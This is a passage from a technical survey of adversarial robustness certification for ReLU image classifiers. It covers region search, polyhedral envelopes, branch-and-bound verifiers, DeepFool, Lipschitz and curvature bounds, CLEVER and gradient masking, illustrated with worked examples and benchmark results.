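From (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.8, the search opens all four regions of the two-unit network, although the fourth is 1.581 away. It finds no decision hyperplane within 0.8 and correctly reports that the input is robust. With ε = 0.9, it finds the tie at 0.849. The method can also fail to decide a robust input. From (1.2, 2.2) with ε = 0.25, it returns "unknown" because the nearest point on a decision hyperplane is 0.243 away but the class does not change there. The input is robust at this ε because its radius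 is 0.283.

The search can still produce an answer if it continues after such a failure. For the same input at ε = 0.3, it first gives the same ambiguous point, but then finds the tie at (1, 2) in the neighbouring region. On four adversarially trained MNIST networks, finishing the queue reduced unknown results from 40 to 15 out of 400.

The next table shows L2 tests at ε = 0.25, on 100 images per network with a limit of 120 seconds each. The Fashion-MNIST networks were trained with the regularizer of Croce and colleagues.

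| Network | Projections: median time | Projections: unknown / timed out | GeoCert: median time | GeoCert: timed out | Mixed-integer solver: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 0.012 s | 4 / 1 | 11.0 s | 9 | 33 |
| MNIST, 6 × 20 | 0.174 s | 5 / 7 | 78.9 s | 42 | 100 |
| MNIST, 3 × 40 | 6.71 s | 3 / 37 | over 120 s | 73 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | 0.025 s | 4 / 1 | 54.9 s | 41 | 100 |
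| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.087 s | 3 / 19 | over 120 s | 67 | 100 |

Where both median runtimes are known, projections were roughly 450 to 2,200 times as fast as GeoCert. Some of this speedup comes from running many projections in parallel on a graphics processor. The loss of completeness mattered little in L2, where the method reproduced every answer that GeoCert reached on the adversarially trained networks, except for three non-robust inputs on the 3 × 40 network.

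Wider networks are harder for the method without special training. Doubling the width of the three-layer MNIST network raised the number of timeouts from 1 to 37. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained to keep its ReLUs stable, the method decided all 100 images at ε = 0.1, in a median time of 0.058 seconds. However, that training greatly reduced accuracy. The network's predictions were provably stable on 86 images, but only 27 of those predictions were correct.

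The method is weaker in L-infinity, where a hyperplane can have many nearest points and the search checks only one. At ε = 0.01, it left 4 to 8 of every 100 images unknown. On the 3 × 20 network, it identified none of the five non-robust inputs that GeoCert found.

A variant with a priority queue returns a lower bound on the radius instead of a yes-or-no answer. After 60 seconds on Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 hidden units, its average L2 bounds were 0.083 to 0.134. Fast-Lin, a relaxation method equivalent to Wong and Kolter's for ReLU networks, gave average bounds of 0.021 to 0.092 in less than two seconds. A longer search can therefore give a larger bound than a relaxation, although five neighbours were too few to match one in the experiments of Croce and colleagues.

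### The polyhedral envelope: one linear bound for a whole ball

A relaxation starts from a ball of radius ε and finds a linear function that stays below the margin everywhere in that ball. Liu and colleagues then apply the margin formula to this function instead of the local affine one. If the lower bound on the margin against class s is ⟨u_s, z⟩ + p_s, the certified radius is

min(ε, d_env), where d_env = min over s of max(0, (⟨u_s, x⟩ + p_s) / ‖u_s‖_q).

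The hyperplanes where these bounds reach zero form a polyhedral envelope around x that lies inside the true decision boundary, at least within the ball. The certificate has the same form as min(d_B, d_D), with the user-chosen radius ε in place of d_B and the distance to the envelope in place of d_D. The linear bounds hold even when ReLUs change state inside the ball.

The calculation is short for the two-unit network at (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.6 in L2, the first unit stays on throughout the ball. The pre-activation of the second ranges from −1.1 to 0.1. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(t) ≤ (t + 1.1)/12. Substituting t = x₁ − 1 gives

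f₁ − f₂ ≥ 3 − (x₁ + x₂) − 3(x₁ + 0.1)/12 = 2.975 − 1.25x₁ − x₂.

At the input, this bound is 1.85 and its gradient has length 1.60, so the envelope is 1.85/1.60 ≈ 1.156 away. Larger balls require looser lines, which bring the envelope closer.

| ε | Linear lower bound on the margin | Distance to the envelope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.975 − 1.25x₁ − x₂ | 1.156 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.708 − 1.504x₁ − 0.942x₂ | 0.836 | 0.8 |
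| 1.0 | 2.271 − 1.604x₁ − 0.854x₂ | 0.574 | 0.574 |

The best choice is ε ≈ 0.815, where the two distances are equal. The relaxation therefore certifies a radius of about 0.815 without searching a second region. The starting region alone certifies 0.5, and the true radius is 0.849.

Fast-Lin and the method of Wong and Kolter either accept or reject the whole ball. At ε = 1 they would certify nothing, while the envelope still certifies a radius of 0.574. This radius also speeds up the search for the best ε. After a failed guess of 1, an ordinary binary search has only an upper bound of 1, while the envelope adds a lower bound of 0.574.

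Liu and colleagues measured this partial credit with ε fixed at 0.1 in L-infinity, which capped each image's certified radius at 0.1. For the one-layer MNIST network trained with the regularizer of Croce and colleagues, the average certified radius rose from 0.066 to 0.083. For an adversarially trained network, it rose from 0.002 to 0.010. The share of images certified at 0.1 does not change, because both methods use the same linear bounds to determine whether the whole ball is safe.

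As the ball grows, more ReLUs can change state and the linear bounds become looser. This also affects training. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues compared training with their envelope to training with CROWN-IBP, which combines linear bounds with simple ranges for each activation. The envelope network had lower verified error at an L-infinity size of 0.1 (3.52% against 3.90%) but higher verified error at 0.4 (20.12% against 18.58%). Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to looser bounds and partly to harder optimisation.

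### Complete verifiers and the number of regions

Most complete verifiers combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. They try a relaxation first. If it fails, they choose one ReLU, treat its on and off states as separate cases, and relax each case.

In the two-unit example, a single split on the second unit is enough. This gives two cases to check, whereas GeoCert, which orders regions by distance, opened three regions. Suppose ε is just below 0.849. In the part of the ball where the second unit is off, the margin is at least 0.79. Where it is on, the first unit must be on too, so the margin is exactly 6 − 4x₁ − x₂, which stays positive until the distance reaches 0.849.

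The saving can be exponential. Suppose there are 30 inputs, with f₁ = 3 and f₂ = ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x₃₀), and every coordinate of the starting point is 0.01. The nearest tie in L-infinity is 0.09 away, at the point in the starting region where every coordinate is 0.1. Every ReLU boundary is only 0.01 away, so the ball of radius 0.09 meets all 2³⁰ regions, more than a billion. A search in order of distance must open every one to prove that none contains a nearer tie.

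A single bound on the gradient avoids the neighbour search and relaxation. The margin at the input is 2.7, and the L1 norm of the margin's gradient is at most 30 everywhere, so no tie can be closer than 2.7/30 = 0.09 in L∞ distance. Because the general problem is NP-complete, such a shortcut is unlikely to exist for every network.

In practice, training largely determines whether a complete verifier finishes. Liu and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, at an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.1. The table gives the share of images on which an attack succeeded and the share each verifier could not certify as correct and robust.

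| Training | Attack | Mixed-integer solver | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 9.00% | 100% | 97.94% |
| Regularizer of Croce and colleagues | 17.82% | 24.90% | 33.75% |
| Polyhedral envelope | 7.45% | 7.69% | 11.71% |

For the envelope network, the solver determines whether almost every image is robust, and about 4% of images are robust although the relaxation cannot prove it. The adversarially trained network, like the convolutional one described earlier, resists most attacks, but the solver does not certify any images for it.

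A verifier can finish and still certify a network that differs from the one being run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that verification tools usually analyse an exported copy of the network, and the conversion can change details such as padding or preprocessing. Its framework defines the network in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and uses the same definition to run the network and to check certificates from external tools.

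## The margin-to-gradient ratio as an estimate: DeepFool, Lipschitz bounds and curvature

Region searches and complete verifiers often run out of time on networks with only a few hundred ReLUs. The hyperplane distance d_D remains easy to compute on much larger networks, even where d_B is too small to be useful. There, d_D is only a linear extrapolation, the distance at which the margin with the smallest margin-to-gradient ratio would reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. Its accuracy depends on how much the gradient changes before the nearest tie.

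### DeepFool: repeating the linear step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned the ratio into an attack:

1. At the current point, compute the margin and margin gradient for every competing class, and find the nearest decision hyperplane.
2. Move to the nearest point on that hyperplane.
3. Run the network there. If it still predicts the original class, return to step 1.
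4. Otherwise, add up the steps and multiply the total by 1.02, to get clear of the tie.

For other norms, the dual norm replaces the L2 norm in step 1, and the update moves in the direction that attains equality in Hölder's inequality.

The final perturbation changes the class, so its length is an upper bound on the robustness radius. For images, this holds only if the final point also lies in the image box. The first step has length d_D, which alone is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the exact case, the first step reaches the nearest tie, and DeepFool's answer is 2% too long because of the final multiplication.

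In the two-unit network from earlier, the first step can be too short or too long. From (1.2, 2.2), the first L2 step has length 0.243 and ends at (0.965, 2.141), where the class is unchanged. The gradient there is (1, 1) instead of (4, 1), and a second step reaches a tie at (0.912, 2.088). The total perturbation has length 0.309, or 0.315 after the multiplication, while the true radius is 0.283.

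DeepFool's first step from (0.5, 0.5) has length 1.414 and ends at (1.5, 1.5), well past the tie. DeepFool stops there because the class has changed. Searching back along the same line would find a tie at distance 0.990 from the starting point, still 17% more than the true radius of 0.849, because the step also points in the wrong direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. They report that it usually needs fewer than three iterations. On LeNet, a small MNIST network, its average perturbation was 20% as long as the image vector and took 0.11 seconds per image to compute. An earlier optimisation method averaged 25% and took over 4 seconds. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for ImageNet photographs, DeepFool's average was 0.19%.

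The DeepFool paper also compares its method with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the loss gradient. In L2, DeepFool's perturbations were roughly 4 to 25 times shorter. This comparison favors DeepFool because the sign method is designed for L-infinity, and the paper used one perturbation size for the whole dataset, large enough to change 90% of the predictions. In L-infinity, DeepFool's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times smaller. Finding shorter perturbations than two other methods does not establish how close DeepFool's are to the minimum.

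### Dividing by the largest gradient in a ball

A lower bound has to allow for gradients steeper than the one at the input. Hein and Andriushchenko do this by taking the largest gradient norm over a ball. Let G_s(R) be the largest value of ‖∇m_s(z)‖_q over all z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ R. Their theorem states that

r_p(x) ≥ max over R > 0 of min( R, min over s ≠ c of m_s(x) / G_s(R) ).

The proof bounds the change in the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ. This change is the integral of ⟨∇m_s, δ⟩, and by Hölder's inequality it is at most ‖δ‖_p times the average gradient norm along the line. If the line stays in the ball, that average is at most G_s(R), so the margin cannot reach zero until ‖δ‖_p is at least m_s(x)/G_s(R). The cap at R is necessary because G_s(R) bounds gradients only inside the ball.

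The local certificate is the special case of the theorem where R = d_B. The ball then lies in one affine region, where the gradient is the constant w_s, so the second term in the minimum is d_D and the theorem gives min(d_D, d_B).

The theorem as stated requires continuous gradients, which a ReLU network doesn't have. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extend it to ReLU networks with one-sided directional derivatives. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use the gradients of the adjoining regions instead. They state that lemma for convex functions, but the bound also holds for non-convex margins. In both versions, G_s(R) becomes the largest gradient norm among the affine regions that the ball meets.

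Choosing R larger than d_B can give a larger certificate. At (−1, −1) in the two-unit network, the gradient is zero and the local certificate is 1.41. The margin there is 3, and no gradient within a distance of 2 is longer than √2. The second term is therefore 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and R = 2 gives a certificate of 2.

The local gradient at (1.2, 2.2) has length √17, the largest anywhere in the plane. The ratio 1/√17 ≈ 0.243 is therefore a valid lower bound on the robustness radius, even though it exceeds d_B = 0.2 and the exact case doesn't apply.

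Replacing the average gradient by the maximum loses some accuracy, which one can recover by letting the bound depend on distance. If no gradient at distance t from the input is longer than L(t), the margin stays positive until the distance r at which

∫₀ʳ L(t) dt = m(x).

At (0.5, 0.5), L is √2 up to a distance of 0.5 and √17 beyond it. The margin of 2 can fall by at most 0.71 over the first 0.5, and losing the remaining 1.29 takes at least another 0.314. This certifies a radius of 0.814, compared with 0.5 from the theorem. The table gives all the L2 values.

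| Input | First step (d_D) | DeepFool, final | Largest gradient in a ball | Gradient bound by distance | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.5) | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| (1.2, 2.2) | 0.243 | 0.315 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.283 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.414 | 1.442 | 0.5 | 0.814 | 0.849 |
| (−1, −1) | Infinite | Cannot start | 2.0 | 2.53 | 2.67 |

G_s(R) is hard to find in a large network because the ball may meet an enormous number of regions. Hein and Andriushchenko derive an explicit upper bound in L2 for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. Their local bounds on the gradient were up to 8 times smaller than bounds from multiplying the norms of whole layers, and the certified radii are larger by the same factor. They write that the technique extends to more layers, but that the computation grows rapidly because almost every path through the network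 needs separate treatment.

### CLEVER: estimating the largest gradient from samples

Weng and colleagues avoid this computation by sampling. To compute their score, CLEVER, they evaluate the margin gradient at random points in the ball, estimate its largest norm there using extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima), and divide the margin by that estimate. The method works on networks as large as ResNet and Inception-v3, and they report that the scores agree well with the L2 and L-infinity sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks find.

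The largest sampled norm is at most the true maximum, so dividing by it can overestimate the radius, and the result is therefore not a certificate. Extrapolation may correct for this but is not guaranteed to.

High dimension makes the problem much worse. In the two-unit network, take the ball of radius 1 around (0.5, 0.5). The steep regions lie beyond x₁ = 1 and fill about 20% of the disc, so at least one of a few dozen random points will almost certainly land there. Now add 782 inputs that don't affect the network's output. The radius is still 0.849, but the part of the ball beyond x₁ = 1 shrinks to less than one part in 10⁴⁸. Any sample drawn in practice will have a gradient of length √2 or less, so the estimated bound is min(1, 1.414) = 1, which is higher than the true radius. Extreme value theory can't correct this, because none of the samples come from the steep regions.

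Real networks have many units, so random samples cross boundaries and capture some variation in the gradient. But a random step in 784 dimensions moves only about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction, while an adversarial perturbation moves entirely along the worst direction.

### Gradient masking

The strongest reason to distrust the ratio is that a network can be almost flat at the input and very steep just beyond it. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a construction that does this to any classifier. Put the function

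h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

in front of the network, applied to each pixel. It rounds the pixel up to the next of c evenly spaced levels. With c = 255 this reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which image files have anyway, so the classifier behaves almost exactly as before. But h is a staircase, and its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. The margin gradient of the combined network is therefore zero at almost every point, and both d_D and the CLEVER score suggest unlimited robustness.

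Strictly, CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. A sampled point then has a nonzero gradient only if it lands on a ramp, and narrowing the ramps can make this arbitrarily unlikely.

A ramp is the difference of two ReLUs, so this second version fits inside an ordinary ReLU network, and the local certificate remains correct there. Every pixel is less than 1/255 from a ramp, where a ReLU changes state, so d_B is tiny and so is the certificate min(d_D, d_B). The result is false only if one reports d_D without comparing it with d_B.

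Goodfellow adds that rounding can have the same effect unintentionally, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates and its gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell whether its score reflects a robust model or a failed estimate.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) handles non-differentiable input transformations by substituting a differentiable approximation in the backward pass, and demonstrates the method on a 121-layer ImageNet network. The staircase closely resembles the identity function, so one would use the identity's derivative in its place. This works for the staircase only if the evaluator knows which component hides the gradient. Goodfellow had already granted that the CLEVER score may be reasonable if the user finds and removes whatever hides the gradient.

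Training can also produce masking without any such component. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) quotes an earlier explanation that, in adversarial training with single-step attacks, a network can minimise its training objective by making the loss impossible to approximate with a linear function. A one-step attack then fails, although harmful perturbations still exist nearby. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric that would make networks comparable, since the usual way to expose masking is to design a stronger attack for each suspect network.

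### A correction for curvature

If the network is smooth, a bound on how fast its gradient can change rules out this kind of surprise. Suppose that the margin gradient at the input has L2 length g and that moving a distance t changes the gradient by at most Kt. The number K is the curvature bound. No gradient at distance t is then longer than g + Kt, and putting L(t) = g + Kt into the integral above gives

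m = g·r + K·r²/2, and therefore r = (−g + √(g² + 2Km)) / K.

The margin stays positive at every distance below r, so r is a lower bound on the radius. With several competing classes, the bound is the smallest r.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive this closed form for any Lp norm, with g in the dual norm. They also derive an upper bound on the radius. Moving a distance r straight against the gradient lowers the margin by at least g·r − K·r²/2, so if 2Km ≤ g², a tie lies within a distance of (g − √(g² − 2Km)) / K.

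If m = 2, g = 4 and K = 3, the plain ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. The lower bound is (−4 + √28)/3 = 0.43 and the upper bound is (4 − √4)/3 = 0.67, so the ratio is within about a third of the true radius. With K = 30, the lower bound falls to 0.26 and the upper bound no longer exists. In general, the ratio is accurate when Km is small compared with g². If g = 0, the ratio is infinite but the lower bound is √(2m/K), or 1.15 for m = 2 and K = 3.

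Whether this improves on dividing by a largest gradient L depends on K. Entesari and colleagues show that it does if

K ≤ 2(m − g·r₀)/r₀², where r₀ = m/L.

In the example, L = 5 gives r₀ = 0.4 and a threshold of 5, so the curvature bound wins with K = 3.

The correction can't be used for a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps at region boundaries and so no finite K exists. Smoothing the ReLU makes K finite, but K is large when the approximation is close. The smooth version that Hein and Andriushchenko use, log(1 + exp(αt))/α, has a largest second derivative of α/4, which grows without limit as the function approaches ReLU. With α = 100 in both units of the two-unit network, adding the units' contributions gives K = 125. The certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) is then about 0.17, a third of what the local certificate gives for the original network.

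K is harder to control in deeper networks. Entesari and colleagues bound it layer by layer. For two functions applied in sequence, the bound includes the second function's curvature multiplied by the square of the first function's largest slope (in L2), so moderately steep early layers can make the bound very large. They therefore propose also using the bound as a penalty during training. A second version of CLEVER, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, estimates the curvature by sampling, so the earlier objection applies again.

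### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

One can also fix the largest slope before training instead of finding it afterwards. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Composing layers multiplies their Lipschitz bounds, so a network of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. A dense layer is 1-Lipschitz in L2 exactly when its weight matrix does not stretch any vector, and ReLU is always 1-Lipschitz.

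Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review of such networks, describe three ways of enforcing the condition: a penalty in the training loss, a formula that turns arbitrary parameters into admissible weights, and an optimiser that moves only among admissible weights. The L2 certificate is then

(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (L√2).

The factor √2 appears because L bounds how fast the whole logit vector changes, and the difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast. The certificate needs one forward pass and no gradient. Only the runner-up class has to be checked, because every class's margin is divided by the same L√2 and the runner-up therefore always has the smallest ratio.

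Brau and colleagues explain that, for two classes with a single 1-Lipschitz score that is zero at the decision boundary, the score serves as a certificate because it never exceeds the distance to the boundary. It equals that distance only if its gradient has length 1, as the gradient of a distance function does, and underestimates it wherever the gradient is shorter. Signed distance classifiers are networks designed to have unit gradients, so their certificate is the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. ReLU activations shorten gradients, whereas GroupSort, which sorts small groups of activations, preserves their length.

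The local ratio m/g is always at least as large as the built-in certificate, because the gradient at the input cannot exceed the built-in bound. If the ratio and the certificate are close, the ratio is nearly a certificate itself. If the gradient at the input is much smaller than the bound, the true radius may be smaller or larger than m/g.

Brau and colleagues compare a standard ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network around one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is only 0.34, but this certifies a radius of about 0.24. Its margin is thus thirty times smaller than the ResNet's, while its radius is at least three times larger. Because the comparison covers only one image, it doesn't establish how typical this is.

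If a 1-Lipschitz network is trained without regard to margins, its certified radii are correct but close to zero. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certificate also depends on computing the constant accurately. The power method, a common algorithm for computing the norm of a weight matrix, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If each of 20 layers had a norm 1% above its computed value, the radius could be overstated by 22%. The review also describes exploitable errors in the reference code for one such method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although most of them had adversarial examples within that distance.

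### How well margins and ratios rank inputs

An estimate whose values are wrong may still rank inputs correctly, which is enough for choosing which images to inspect or which models to test more thoroughly. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) studies whether the logit margin alone can rank inputs this way in robustly trained classifiers. It calls a model margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary.

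The paper measures consistency over a test set with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of inputs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed ones. The two-unit network is too small to be evidence, but it makes the measure concrete:

| Input | Margin | d_D (L2) | True L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
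| (1.2, 2.2) | 1.0 | 0.243 | 0.283 |
| (0.7, 1.8) | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.414 | 0.849 |
| (−1, −1) | 3.0 | Infinite | 2.67 |

Ranking the inputs by margin swaps the second and third, so nine of the ten pairs are in the same order as by radius and τ is 0.8. Ranking them by the ratio puts all ten pairs in the correct order (τ = 1), even though the ratio is infinite for one input and 67% too large for another.

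The margin alone ranks inputs well when their gradients have similar lengths, because dividing every margin by the same number does not change their order. Robust training could plausibly make the lengths similar by limiting steep slopes. Exact distances to the decision boundary are rarely available for a large network, so a study has to use the perturbations that an attack finds. If the attack relies on the same misleading gradients as the ratio, their estimates can agree and both be wrong.

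Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measure how far linear predictions fail in current vision models. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier on top, on the same 994 ImageNet images. Many of the encoders are transformers, for which the ratio is never exact. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated gradient steps and projects back onto the permitted ball after each one. The "budget" is the number of steps, and the ball's L2 radius is fixed at 0.25.

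For each correctly classified image, they compute the ratio for the runner-up class and divide it by the radius ε of the ball:

λ = m / (ε‖w‖_q).

If the margin were linear, the image would survive every attack on that class pair when λ is above 1. Two more numbers measure how far the margin departs from linearity, both in units of ε‖w‖_q, the largest drop that the linear formula predicts. The shortfall κ is the predicted drop minus the actual drop after one step along the gradient. The drift ρ is the additional drop from the repeated attack. The margin after the repeated attack, in the same units, is λ − 1 + κ − ρ.

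At (0.5, 0.5) in the two-unit network, with ε = 0.9, λ is 1.57, so the linear formula predicts that the class will not change. One step lowers the margin by more than predicted, giving κ = −0.32, but does not change the class. The best attack in the ball changes direction to follow the steeper gradient beyond x₁ = 1, which adds a drift of 0.42. The final value is 1.57 − 0.32 − 1 − 0.42 = −0.17, so the class changes.

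The same thing happens on a large scale in real models. For ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, 60.1% of images survived 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% survived 200. Another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points. Across the 42 encoders, survival at 10 steps had a Spearman correlation of −0.006 (a correlation between rankings) with the later loss, so the short test did not predict which models would collapse. The median drift at 10 steps had a correlation of 0.811 with that loss, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.95.

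Part of this success comes from the gradient norm in the denominator. The same extra drop correlated at only 0.580 when unscaled and at 0.488 when divided by the margin. The gradient at the input is therefore a useful scale for comparing models, even where it estimates distance poorly.

The ratio is much less reliable for individual images. For one transformer, Huang, Zhang and colleagues selected images with λ between 1 and 4, which should all survive if the margin is linear, and with nearly the same total departure from the linear prediction after 10 steps. When shortfall and drift were both small, 91.7% of the images survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% when both were large and cancelled out. Some of this difference may come from the ratio itself, because the range of λ is wide, but two-thirds of the second group still had a smaller radius than the linear formula predicts.

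Making a network more linear around its images should make the ratio more accurate, but can also make the ratio smaller. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, training for local linearity reduced the median drift by 1.02 and λ by 0.60, and survival at 50 steps rose by 7.5 percentage points. A training objective that reduced drift while preserving λ raised survival by 25.7 points. The lower provable bounds of Croce and colleagues' d_D-only networks suggest that training on the ratio alone makes it larger but less accurate.

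The results for robustly trained encoders are more encouraging. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared four of them with standard models of the same architecture, and none of the four lost any images between 10 and 200 attack steps. The main difference was in the ratio. The median increase in λ was between 4.3 and 39.2, while drift changed little or fell. However, an increase of 4.3 in λ corresponds to more than 1 in L2 distance, over four times the test radius. The attacks therefore stayed well inside the distance at which the linear formula predicts a tie, and did not test whether the ratio is accurate that far out.
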